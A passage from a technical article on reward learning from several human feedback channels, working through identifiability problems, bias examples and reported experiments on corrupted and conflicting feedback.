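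Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this is true of penalising long running times. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the greedy and indifferent pairs, but not the anti-rational pair, whose two parts are as complex as those of the true pair.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) reports an experiment that shows this problem. The paper fits a neural-network planner and a set of reward functions to 8,000 policies of simulated demonstrators in grid worlds. When the demonstrators were optimal and the fit started with no assumption about them, the fitted model predicted 72.4% of their actions in new layouts, the best of the eight methods compared. But a robot that planned with the inferred rewards earned only 2.6%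 of the available reward. A method given an exact model of the demonstrators predicted 25.7% of their actions, and planning with its inferred rewards earned 98.1%. Choosing the method that predicted best would therefore have meant choosing a reward that was nearly useless for planning, although accuracy is an imperfect score here because several actions are often equally good.

### One more equation, one more unknown

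A second channel doesn't remove the ambiguity if its planner is also unrestricted. Suppose one planner turns the reward function into demonstrations and another turns it into ratings. For any reward function, we can choose a first planner that always returns the observed demonstrations and a second that always returns the observed ratings, so every reward function fits both channels perfectly. This extension to two channels is not in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper.

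In the usual account, combining feedback helps because each new piece can only narrow the set of possible reward functions. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives each piece of feedback a feasible set, which contains every reward function consistent with it, and combines feedback by taking the overlap of these sets. With unrestricted planners, every feasible set contains all reward functions, so the overlap does too, and combining feedback does not narrow the possibilities.

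Suppose the controller wants to know θ, the value to the gardener of watering the lawn on a dry evening, before subtracting 2 points for the water. His demonstrations and his ratings of the lawn contain unknown biases a and b:

θ + a = 3

θ + b = 1

These are two equations with three unknowns, and every row of this table solves them.

| θ | a | b | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −2 | He waters the right amount and rates the lawn's benefits too low |
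| 2 | 1 | −1 | He waters too much and rates too low |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | He waters from habit and his ratings are right |
| −1 | 4 | 2 | Watering would harm him even if the water were free, and both channels hide it |

More data would make the estimates of 3 and 1 more precise, but these values determine only that a − b = 2 and do not constrain θ. A third channel would add an equation and its own unknown bias, so n channels always give n equations with n + 1 unknowns.

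If both channels had given 3, their biases would have to be equal, but they could both be 0 or both be 2. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that either channel is correct. When the channels disagree, at least one must be biased, but the feedback doesn't show which.

A Bayesian method still produces an answer, which depends on what the designer assumes about the biases. Suppose the prior on θ is flat, and the biases are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 for demonstrations and 2 for ratings. With unlimited data, the estimate is

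θ = (3 ÷ 1² + 1 ÷ 2²) ÷ (1 ÷ 1² + 1 ÷ 2²) = 2.6

Swapping the standard deviations changes the estimate from 2.6 to 1.4. The controller waters the lawn at 2.6 but not at 1.4, so the decision depends on which standard deviations the designer assumes. The designer can't tell from the data which assumption is better, because both imply that the gap a − b has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, and so make the observed gap of 2 equally likely.

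Extra data has little effect on this. If each observation has a noise of 5 points, 25 observations in each channel give an estimate of 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1.2. With 2,500 in each, the estimate is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 0.90, close to its floor of 0.89. A controller that allows for bias at least remains uncertain, whereas the calculated uncertainty of the fixed human models in the earlier examples would have shrunk to zero around a wrong value.

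Extra channels lower the floor only if their biases are independent. Four channels with independent biases of standard deviation 1 would reduce it to 0.5. But if the channels' biases have a shared part with standard deviation 1, the floor cannot fall below 1. No amount of feedback could separate the shared part from θ, because it affects every channel exactly as a change in θ would.

A designer who doesn't trust any distribution for the biases might still set limits on them. If a is at most 2 in either direction and b at most 1, the demonstrations put θ between 1 and 5 and the ratings put it between 0 and 2, so θ must be between 1 and 2. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is an estimate of 1.5, at most 0.5 from the truth. Watering is worth no more than its cost throughout this range, so the controller can skip it. If both limits were 0.5,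 the ranges would not overlap, and the designer would know that at least one limit was wrong but not which one.

### Watching and intervening

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who learn from experience. A user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a success rate she doesn't know, and favours those that seem to work. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and she mistakes half of all failures for successes. She then perceives success rates of 90% and 70%. An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs, whose options really succeeded at those rates, would make each sequence of choices with the same probability. So an observer who sees only the choices and doesn't know the real success rates can't do better than guess whether she is biased.

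An observer can sometimes separate bias from preference by making a user's chosen option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, but a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it, because she discounts failures more heavily the more confident she is. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures separates the two as reliably as desired, provided that the user starts out confident enough in the option. The test can't detect the bias of a user who only overlooks some successes, because she sees the forced failures just as an unbiased user would. Whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias is an open question.

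For several channels, an experiment helps only to the extent that designers know how it changes the bias. Suppose the gardener's rating form shows a photograph of a perfect lawn, and removing the photograph raises the value implied by his ratings from 1 to 1.8. The photograph accounted for −0.8 of the bias, but his ratings may have other biases that the experiment didn't remove.

### Restricting the biases

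Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and lapses, so people must share such assumptions. A designer still has to find assumptions that are strong enough to determine θ and still roughly true.

Allowing only a few kinds of bias can still leave the anti-rational pair possible. This happens in the method of Hosseini and colleagues, which needs most experts to be reliable to determine the sign of the reward. The method starts with a reward of zero and equal weight on every expert, so the larger group sets the direction early in training.

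Even a small family of biases can include some that are hard to estimate. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to notice or overlook ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They gave their method the reward function and 125 trips by each driver. It estimated the bias about cones well and the bias about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the car's importance to the plan outweighed the drivers' habits of attention.

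Another restriction is to assume that mistakes fade with practice. For the gardener, this would mean that a eventually falls to zero, which gives θ = 3. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a demonstrator whose average loss compared with the best fixed behaviour falls to zero. An observer can then do well by guessing that the latest action was the best one, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it was than the others. This limits the assumption's use in fusion, which needs the sizes of rewards to trade one feature against another. The paper does give a guarantee for sizes when the demonstrator is noisily rational and her own estimates of the rewards converge to the truth.

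Several channels can provide as many equations as unknowns and still fail to separate bias from preference. Suppose the gardener also grows roses. His demonstrations give 3 for the lawn and 5 for the roses, and his ratings give 1 and 3. If each channel has one constant bias for both plants, there are four equations and four unknowns. But adding 1 to the value of both plants and subtracting 1 from both biases leaves every equation satisfied. The controller can learn that the roses are worth 2 points more than the lawn, but not whether either is worth the water.

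### Biases that carry over between tasks

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so that a system can learn the planner from many tasks at once. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and still not enough, since a planner that always minimises reward could also be shared across tasks. They therefore also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the rewards are known for some tasks.

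To use near-optimality, they first trained the network to imitate optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. To use known rewards, they trained it on 7,000 policies whose rewards it was given, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. Across twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator, the robot earned 86% of the available reward with near-optimality and 90% with known rewards. It earned 80% when they assumed noisy rationality and 67% when they assumed perfect optimality. But the network planned only approximately, so for optimal demonstrators the robot earned about 87%, compared with 98.1% using the exact model.

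Assuming near-optimality doesn't work well when channels disagree. The gardener's demonstrations and ratings can't both be unbiased, so the designer would have to decide how far each may depart from perfection, which amounts to choosing the standard deviations of 1 and 2 again. Using known rewards works better. If the controller knows that watering the roses is worth 4, the biases must be 1 and −1, and watering the lawn is worth 2. One known value is enough here only because both channels cover the roses and each channel's bias is the same for both plants.

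A known reference can be necessary even with a single channel. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each answer's reward with an average and a spread. As with β, comparisons alone can't determine the scale, but judging individual answers against two fixed thresholds removes this ambiguity.

### Irrationality as evidence

Chan and colleagues found that irrational behaviour sometimes reveals more about a reward function than perfectly rational behaviour does, provided the bias is known and modelled correctly. In one of their grid worlds, a rational person walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so her route reveals its value.

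In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned 3 steps ahead revealed about half the information needed to identify the right one. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead revealed almost none, because they drove much the same way under all four. In small random environments, every type of irrationality tested was, at some strength, more informative than rationality, except for a distorted perception of gains and losses.

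This benefit carries over to several channels. If the human model for each channel is right, multiplying the likelihoods is correct, and a biased channel can supply information that an unbiased one lacks. But someone has to know the bias from another source. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often still gave much better inference than assuming noisy rationality. That is encouraging, but their random environments allowed only 64 possible reward functions, which excludes the very large offsetting rewards behind Skalse and Abate's worst cases. The tests also used only simulated people.

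### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do without a planner. They collect examples of behaviour together with the reward function behind each one, then train a neural network to predict the reward of any situation s directly from the behaviour T. Training minimises the average of

(predicted reward of s given T − true reward of s)²

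The best possible prediction of the reward of s is its average over all the reward functions that could explain that behaviour, weighted by their probabilities. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the method approaches this prediction as the amount of data grows without limit, and that acting on the prediction gives the highest expected return. The theorem requires a sufficiently flexible network, successful training, and labelled situations that cover every situation the system may later reach. It also requires the behaviour and rewards in use to come from the same distribution as those in training.

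In simulation, the method learned from gestures that never completed the task: a robot arm reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for the true rewards, while standard imitation methods made no progress. This took 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 labelled situations. On a harder kind of demonstration for the same task, performance fell from 78% to 2% when training used only 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each. In regions the labels didn't cover, the network sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could exploit.

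The method extends naturally to several channels, although Schwarzer and colleagues didn't test that. A network given both demonstrations and ratings could learn each channel's typical bias and how strongly the biases are correlated. Suppose that among gardeners with known values of θ, demonstrations average 1.5 too high and ratings 0.5 too low. Subtracting these biases from the observed 3 and 1 gives 1.5 in both channels, so the lawn isn't worth the water.

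Now suppose this gardener belongs to a group whose demonstrations are usually 0.5 too high and whose ratings are usually 1.5 too low. Correcting for these errors in the same way gives 2.5 in both channels, so the lawn is worth the water after all. His feedback fits both groups exactly, so the controller could not detect that it had learned from the wrong group.

Collecting the training data is hard for the same reason calibrating β is: people must act on a reward function the designer already knows. A gardener who habitually overwaters may not do so when watering to earn points on a screen, and the training data would then miss the bias it was meant to measure.

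## Four feedback types with one corrupted at a time

The worked examples so far had one or two unknown weights and errors of a convenient size. Neural networks trained on larger tasks may behave differently. Baur and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained a reward model on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together, then corrupted one feedback type at a time.

### One reward model with four likelihoods

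Each channel keeps its own likelihood, and all four share one neural network, the reward encoder. For every step of a trajectory, the encoder outputs a bell curve over possible rewards, with a mean and a variance. A second network estimates Q, the total reward still obtainable after an action, because the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops need it. Training maximises

sum over channels of log P(feedback | reward, Q) − λ₁ × (distance from the prior) + λ₂ × (agreement between reward and Q)

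The agreement term is high when the reward for a step is close to Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. Like the noise parameters, λ₂ implicitly weights the channels. Demonstrations and stops affect the reward encoder only through Q, so a larger λ₂ gives them more influence on the learned reward. An automated search tuned λ₂ separately for each combination of channels.

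In a small grid world, Baur and colleagues found that each kind of feedback left a recognisable pattern in the learned reward. Demonstrations determined the reward along the demonstrated path but left it undetermined on most other squares. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes gave high rewards to squares that people merely pass through often. Ratings located the goal but gave little information about the squares around it, and stops marked the bad regions.

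The main tests used three grid worlds (cliff, sparse and trap) and three standard control tasks. For each grid, simulated people supplied 1 demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. A learned reward's score is the true return of a policy trained on it, scaled so that a policy that moves at random scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

### The corruption test

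To corrupt a channel, Baur and colleagues changed how the simulated person behaved and left the human model as it was.

- For comparisons, the person's β was 0.01 and the model assumed 5. If one clip is better by 1 point per step, such a person picks it 50.25% of the time, while the model expects 99.3%.
- For demonstrations, β was 0.1 and the model assumed 10, so the demonstrator wandered almost at random unless one move was much better than the others.
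- For ratings, the person's impression of each clip had extra random noise, with a standard deviation of 2, that the model left out.
- For stops, the person was 20 times more tolerant of mistakes than the model assumed.

The table gives the share of the uncorrupted score that remained. The "alone" columns are for a learner with only the corrupted channel, and the "all" columns are for a learner with all four.

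| Corrupted channel | Cliff, alone | Sparse, alone | Trap, alone | Cliff, all | Sparse, all | Trap, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Demonstrations | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Ratings | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Stops | 0.35 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| All four | – | – | – | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

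With stops alone in the trap grid, all ten corrupted runs scored 46.1, which was also the average without corruption. The learner probably settled on the same poor policy either way, so the ratio of 1.00 doesn't mean that stops are robust.

With all four channels present, corrupting comparisons, ratings or stops alone left at least 90% of the score. Corrupting the demonstration alone left 38% to 77%, and corrupting all four left 43% to 56%. Baur and colleagues conclude that the demonstration channel limited the damage and that the errors did not compound.

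The claim that errors don't compound fits two of the three grids. In the cliff and sparse grids, corrupting all four channels did about as much damage as corrupting the demonstration alone. But in the trap grid, the losses and gains from corrupting each channel separately add up to a net loss of 16 points, while corrupting all four together caused a loss of 42. With ten runs per condition and standard errors of up to 9 points, this is only weak evidence of compounding.

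### Worse than leaving the demonstration out

Comparing the learner that had a corrupted demonstration with learners that had no demonstration reveals a more serious result that the ratios don't show.

| Feedback | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four channels, demonstration corrupted | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| Comparisons alone | 59.2 | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| Ratings alone | 41.1 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
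| Stops alone | 84.1 | 90.0 | 46.1 |
| Worst pair without demonstrations | 72.1 | 70.6 | 64.1 |
| Best pair without demonstrations | 91.9 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Corrupted demonstration alone | 15.0 | 9.9 | 43.0 |

In the cliff and sparse grids, the learner with three sound channels and one corrupted demonstration did worse than a learner with any one of the sound channels alone. Discarding the demonstration would probably have raised its score by 20 points or more. This is a large case of harmful fusion, but it isn't error amplification, because a learner with only the corrupted demonstration did even worse.

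The scores are noisy. In the sparse grid, a score of 50 with a standard error of 16.7 is what five perfect runs and five worthless ones would give. The gap between this score and the score for stops alone is about two standard errors. In the cliff grid, the gap is 46 points, more than three times the standard error of the combined score. Baur and colleagues warn in notes published with their code that retraining a single run on different hardware can change its score, although the averages should hold.

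One bad demonstration did much more damage than 256 bad stops, and a likely reason is the kind of mistake each corruption causes. When a person stops the system too rarely, the model infers that the system's mistakes were small, which flattens the reward without favouring any particular route. When a person wanders at random and the model assumes near-perfect play, it infers at every step that the move she happened to make was the best one. The usefulness of the channel can't be the whole explanation, since stops alone outscored demonstrations alone in the cliff grid.

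### How far the test counts against amplification

Every combination in the test did at least as well as its worst channel alone. With all four channels corrupted, the combined score was 20 points above the best corrupted channel in the sparse grid, 8 points above it in the trap grid, and 4 points below it in the cliff grid, a difference well within the noise. These results offer limited reassurance because the test didn't create the conditions for amplification, which requires each channel to carry the most information about the feature on which it is biased.

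None of the four corruptions biases the learned reward in a particular direction. A wrong β changes the scale of the reward that a channel supports. So does a wrong tolerance for stops, because the stop model uses only the product of the tolerance parameter λ and the size of the mistake. The extra rating noise averages to zero. With unlimited data, a channel corrupted in one of these ways would still rank policies roughly correctly by itself. The damage in the table comes mostly from the small amount of data, especially the single demonstration, and from the learner's misplaced confidence in it. The test therefore resembles the travel app, whose assumed noise levels were wrong, much more than the delivery robot, whose teachers were hurried or anchored.

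The strengths of the corruptions aren't comparable either. The model overestimated β by a factor of 500 for comparisons and 100 for demonstrations, and no common unit lets us compare these factors with a standard deviation of 2 for ratings. The amounts of feedback also differed. A bad demonstration among 20 good ones would presumably have done less harm than a bad demonstration that was the learner's only example. We therefore can't conclude from the table that demonstrations are generally the most dangerous feedback type to get wrong.

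Redundancy among the feedback types also helped the combined learner. Without corruption, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.7 in the cliff grid, so the learner had little need for comparisons or stops. The corruption test's results include only the returns of the trained policies. A reward can become much less accurate without changing the policy trained on it, so the returns may understate the errors in the reward.

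A small extension of this experiment would properly test amplification. Simulated demonstrators could consistently overvalue one kind of square and simulated raters another, with most demonstrations crossing the first kind and most rated clips crossing the second. Based on the robot example, the combined policy should seek out both kinds of square.

### Losses without any corruption

Combining two channels can give a lower score than using the better one alone, even when every human model is right. Baur and colleagues tested all six pairs of channels in all six environments. In 19 of the 36 cases, the pair scored below the better of its two channels, and in 10 of those it did so by more than 5 points. The pair scored below both channels in only two cases, each time by less than a point.

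All four channels together did better than the best single channel in the three grids, equally well on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), and slightly worse on Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum). LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, was the exception.

| Feedback in LunarLander | Score |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 115.7 |
| Demonstrations and ratings | 105.6 |
| Demonstrations and stops | 104.5 |
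| All four | 93.5 |
| Demonstrations and comparisons | 75.6 |
| Stops | 69.3 |
| Ratings | 56.6 |
| Comparisons | 47.5 |

A score above 100 means that the policy did better than one trained on the true reward, which can happen because some rewards are easier to learn from than others. Every addition to the demonstrations lowered the score, and adding comparisons lowered it by 40 points. The simulated people behaved as the human models assumed, so misspecified models can't explain the drop. The likely causes are the approximations in the method and the difficulty of training a policy on the learned reward.

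The amount of feedback from each channel seems to matter too. In the main test, the four-channel learner in LunarLander had 800 pieces of feedback, only 32 of which were demonstrations. In a further test, Baur and colleagues gave every combination of channels the same total amount of feedback, 256 pieces in LunarLander and 64 in the other environments, and used a search to choose how to divide it among the channels. The four-channel learner then scored 112.4 in LunarLander, 19 points more than in the main test, with less than a third of the feedback.

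In the grids, the equal budget had the opposite effect. In the main test, the four-channel learner used 385 pieces of feedback and the comparisons-only learner used 64. With 64 pieces each, the four-channel learner was level with the best single channel in the cliff grid (61.9 against 61.6) and fell behind it in the sparse grid (52.9 against 70.0) and the trap grid (46.3 against 74.5). A large part of its advantage in the main test therefore came from more feedback, although demonstrations and ratings together still reached 99.1 in the cliff grid and 88.2 in the sparse grid. The search may account for part of the shortfall, since it could have come close to 74.5 in the trap grid by giving nearly the whole budget to comparisons.

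An independent study, *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025), also found that demonstrations alone did best in a version of LunarLander. It treated demonstrated behaviour as better than anything the system had done so far. Over 16 runs, it compared a full budget of each feedback type alone with a mixture containing half of each budget. All the feedback was simulated.

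| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4960 ± 574 | −163 ± 20 | 1510 ± 491 |
| Demonstrations | 5020 ± 555 | −34 ± 26 | 3000 ± 390 |
| Half of each | 5650 ± 386 | −140 ± 50 | 2630 ± 322 |
| Half good and half bad demonstrations | 2870 ± 609 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |

The figures are true returns with standard errors, and Half Cheetah and Ant are simulated running robots. The mixture of comparisons and demonstrations won on Half Cheetah and lost on Ant and Lunar Lander, but only the loss on Lunar Lander approaches two standard errors. Replacing half of the good demonstrations with bad ones, which the learner correctly took as examples of what to avoid, caused a much clearer loss on Ant, lowering the return by about three quarters. There are many ways to run badly, so seeing some of them teaches the learner much less than seeing good running. In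 a fourth task, walking along a cliff, the same replacement raised the average return from 580 to 883, although the difference was only about 1.4 standard errors.

### Joint learning against averaging

Baur and colleagues also compared their method with the simplest alternative, training a separate reward model on each channel and averaging the results.

| Environment | Best single channel | Averaged rewards | Joint learning |
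|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 84.1 | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Sparse | 95.0 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Trap | 78.3 | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 | 59.9 | 93.5 |

Averaging the channels' rewards never beat the best single channel, and it did worse than joint learning in every case. This is consistent with the proof that adding rewards preserves the ranking of policies, because the proof assumes that each channel's reward already ranks them correctly. A reward model trained on one demonstration can't meet that assumption, because its values for most squares are guesses.

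Baur and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in scale and shaping between the separate models, and to the lost chance to fill gaps in one channel with feedback from another. In theory, shaping should do no harm, since it doesn't affect how the average ranks policies. Differences in scale matter more, since they let a poor channel with large rewards outweigh a good one with small rewards.

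The comparison with averaging strongly supports joint learning in practice when the human models are right. It doesn't show which method is safer when they are wrong, because the averaging test used uncorrupted feedback. If the feedback had included a random demonstration, averaging would have limited that channel to a fixed share of the reward, whereas under joint learning it lowered the score below that of the sound channels.

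### Averages that matched the best type and averages that did not

Averaging has worked better when feedback is plentiful. Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, with 10,000 pieces of each type. Four were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, and corrections, in which an expert shows a better version of what the system did. The other two were descriptions, which score a group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such groups.

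In one set of experiments, Metz and colleagues averaged the rewards learned from all six feedback types. The average matched the best single type on Half Cheetah, but on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it did no better than a typical single type and sometimes worse. They also tried giving each type less weight where its reward model was uncertain. This sometimes failed too, and they suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poor. Such weighting could not have corrected a biased feedback type anyway, because a reward model trained on plenty of biased feedback also has low uncertainty.

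Preliminary experiments on Half Cheetah traced much of the trouble to corrections, which performed worst of all the types when used alone. When Metz and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a common range and averaged two types, every pair without corrections beat both of its members. Combinations of three types also did much better without corrections. These results come from four training runs, but they show that averaging can work well when each type has enough data to determine most of the reward.

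The simulated corrections in the main experiments were all accurate, because the simulation kept a correction only if it achieved a higher return than the original behaviour. A channel can therefore lower the combined result even when its feedback contains no false information, if the reward learned from it is a poor guide for training a policy.

Metz and colleagues also tested how errors affected each feedback type. They added random noise to the underlying rewards before deriving ratings and comparisons, so close comparisons flipped more often than clear ones. For demonstrations, they disturbed the recorded situations and actions. Descriptions were the most robust. Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those learned from demonstrations, which had a low correlation to begin with. A moderate amount of noise sometimes improved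 the trained policies, especially with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from drawing fine distinctions between similar clips.

The tests covered one noisy feedback type at a time, so they don't show how noise affects a combination. They do show that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward is a poor predictor of how well the policy performs. On Ant, the learned rewards correlated well with the true one, but the policies did badly. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, some policies came close to the expert's level even though their rewards correlated much less. Dropping the feedback types with the lowest correlation could therefore remove a useful one.

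### Demonstrations that held an agent back

Even before these methods existed, adding a weak channel could worsen the results from a strong one. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined expert demonstrations with comparisons of clips in nine video games, while hiding the score from the agent. The agent began by imitating the expert, and a penalty throughout training discouraged it from valuing other actions above the expert's. They trained the reward model on comparisons between 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program made these comparisons using the true score.

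Demonstrations helped greatly in four games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where comparisons alone produced no progress. In the racing game Enduro, adding demonstrations lowered the agent's score from about 1,600 to about 1,200. The version with demonstrations also labelled the expert's clips as better than the agent's early ones. The expert averaged only 641, so the penalty kept pulling the agent back towards play worse than its own. Extra comparisons raised the score only when there were no demonstrations.

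Ibarz and colleagues tried fading out the penalty during training. This improved results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the expert was far better than the agent. A single rule for how much to trust demonstrations therefore didn't suit all the games. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to the demonstrations seriously damaged performance unless the system also generated comparisons from the demonstrations.

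These results are weaker evidence about fusion than the more recent ones, because the demonstrations acted mainly on the policy and only sometimes on the reward model. But this is the only experiment here that included human annotators, and some of their errors consistently leaned in one direction. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes favoured dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In all three games, the agents did clearly worse than those trained on the program's answers. Random labelling mistakes, at a rate of 5% to 10%, explain part of the loss in Montezuma's Revenge. All of these runs included the expert's demonstrations, which did not correct the annotators'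 bias.

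## Stated and revealed wishes that contradict each other

Sometimes two channels conflict so sharply that at least one human model must be wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. Learning from her words may give high confidence that she prefers toast, while learning from her choices gives equally high confidence that she prefers cake. Perhaps she praised the toast only to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily and gives in to temptation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the combined result to preserve this uncertainty until the system learns more, and they don't try to decide which explanation is right.

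People's words and choices often differ in practice, though usually less than Alice's. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the stated interests of 698 news readers with what they clicked on. The stated interests included the most-clicked category for 77% of readers, but the overall mix of categories matched only moderately (the average cosine similarity was 0.45, where 1 means identical proportions). *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) looked for sharper conflicts among young adults. Participants had a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, and also divided ten coins among the kinds of content they wanted to see. The study recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. Some of these gaps may be noise, because a minute of scrolling is weak evidence of what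 anyone wants.

### How two confident sources produce a third answer

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if the human models are correct and each of two feedback sources resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. Alice's case is different because her words and her choices give opposite answers to the same question.

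Let x be how many more points toast is worth to Alice than cake. Suppose the likelihood from her words is a bell curve that peaks at x = 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the likelihood from her choices is a bell curve of the same width that peaks at x = −2. The calculations about Alice's food are illustrations, not published results. The table shows each likelihood as a fraction of its own peak.

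| x | Words | Choices | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (prefers toast) | 1 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 0 (indifferent) | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| −2 (prefers cake) | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1 | 10⁻⁸⁷ |

Every value of x fits the two sources very badly, but x = 0, which means indifference, fits least badly. Normalising rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to 1, giving a narrow bell curve around 0 with 95% of the probability between −0.28 and 0.28. This implies that Alice almost certainly doesn't care what she eats, although indifference is ten standard deviations from each source's estimate. The curve would be just as narrow if her words and choices had agreed, because its width depends only on the widths of the two likelihoods. A designer could detect the conflict from the total before normalising, but not from the final estimate.

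With more than two possibilities, the product can be largest for one that nobody mentioned. Suppose the system is estimating which of three foods Alice likes best, and starts by giving each the same probability.

| Favourite | Probability from words | Probability from choices | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.08 |
| Cake | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Pasta | 0.00999 | 0.00999 | 0.83 |

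Each source alone gives pasta a probability of about 1%, but combining them raises it to 83%. This happens because each source gives the other's most likely option an even lower probability than it gives pasta. The result therefore depends on the tiny probabilities a human model assigns to unlikely cases, which are the probabilities a designer has the least reason to trust.

One remedy is to use likelihoods with heavy tails, which treat large errors as rare but possible. If we replace both bell curves with Cauchy distributions (a standard heavy-tailed shape) that have the same peaks and a scale of 0.2, the product has one peak near 2 and another near −2, and only about 8% of the probability lies between −1 and 1. The system would then assign high probability to Alice strongly preferring one of the two foods, without identifying which. But if the likelihood for her words is the only one with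 heavy tails, the estimate moves to −1.98 and her words have almost no effect. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, by O’Hagan and Pericchi, reviews proofs that such models reject some of their sources as the conflict grows, but says the proofs fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use. The designer also has to choose which source gets the heavier tails, and so has to decide in advance which source to trust more.

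### Four requirements for a combined distribution

Krasheninnikov and colleagues combine two finished reward functions, one from each source, and assume that each is a weighted sum of known features. A household robot using the result can't wait until it knows everything about its owner before it bakes a cake. It has to act while uncertain, ask useful questions, and avoid steps it can't undo if it turns out to be wrong. They derive four desiderata for the distribution that combines the two reward functions from these needs.

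The distribution should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other. This guards against errors that affect features separately, as with the delivery robot, where one input is right about the lawn and the other about the chime.

It should also include intermediate trade-offs. In their example, an assistant can book Alice a 9-hour flight for $1, a 5-hour flight for $2, a 2-hour flight for $6 or a 1-hour flight for $9. Her words imply weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, which favour the $9 flight, while her past bookings imply −9 and −1, which favour the $1 flight. If an hour is really worth $2 to her, the $6 flight is best. Swapping weights between the inputs never selects that flight, because the only new trade-off it creates weights dollars and hours equally, which favours the $2 flight.

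The distribution should be informative about behaviour, meaning that if both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most reward functions in the distribution should lead to it too. The strong version applies this to each feature separately. For example, if both inputs have the robot use soap when it washes dishes, so does every reward function in the distribution, whatever else the inputs disagree about. The medium version applies only when the inputs lead to the same behaviour on every feature. The weak version applies only when every feature-by-feature mixture of the inputs leads to that behaviour as well.

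Finally, the distribution should be balanced, meaning that the behaviours favoured by the two inputs occur about equally often. Otherwise a robot that tries to keep both possibilities open would mostly protect one of them.

Keeping more reward functions possible makes it harder for a robot to decide how to act. Suppose one input gives cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the other gives toast 3 and cake 0, and both give pasta 1. The robot has one jar of flour, which it can either keep for pasta or turn into dough for cake or toast. A mixture that takes each weight from either input could give both cake and toast 0 and value only pasta, so a robot that keeps every mixture possible must leave the flour alone. But under both inputs, the highest-weighted food is made from dough, so a robot that trusts what the inputs have in common should make dough. No method can do both, and the right choice depends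 on whether errors are likely to affect each food's weight separately.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

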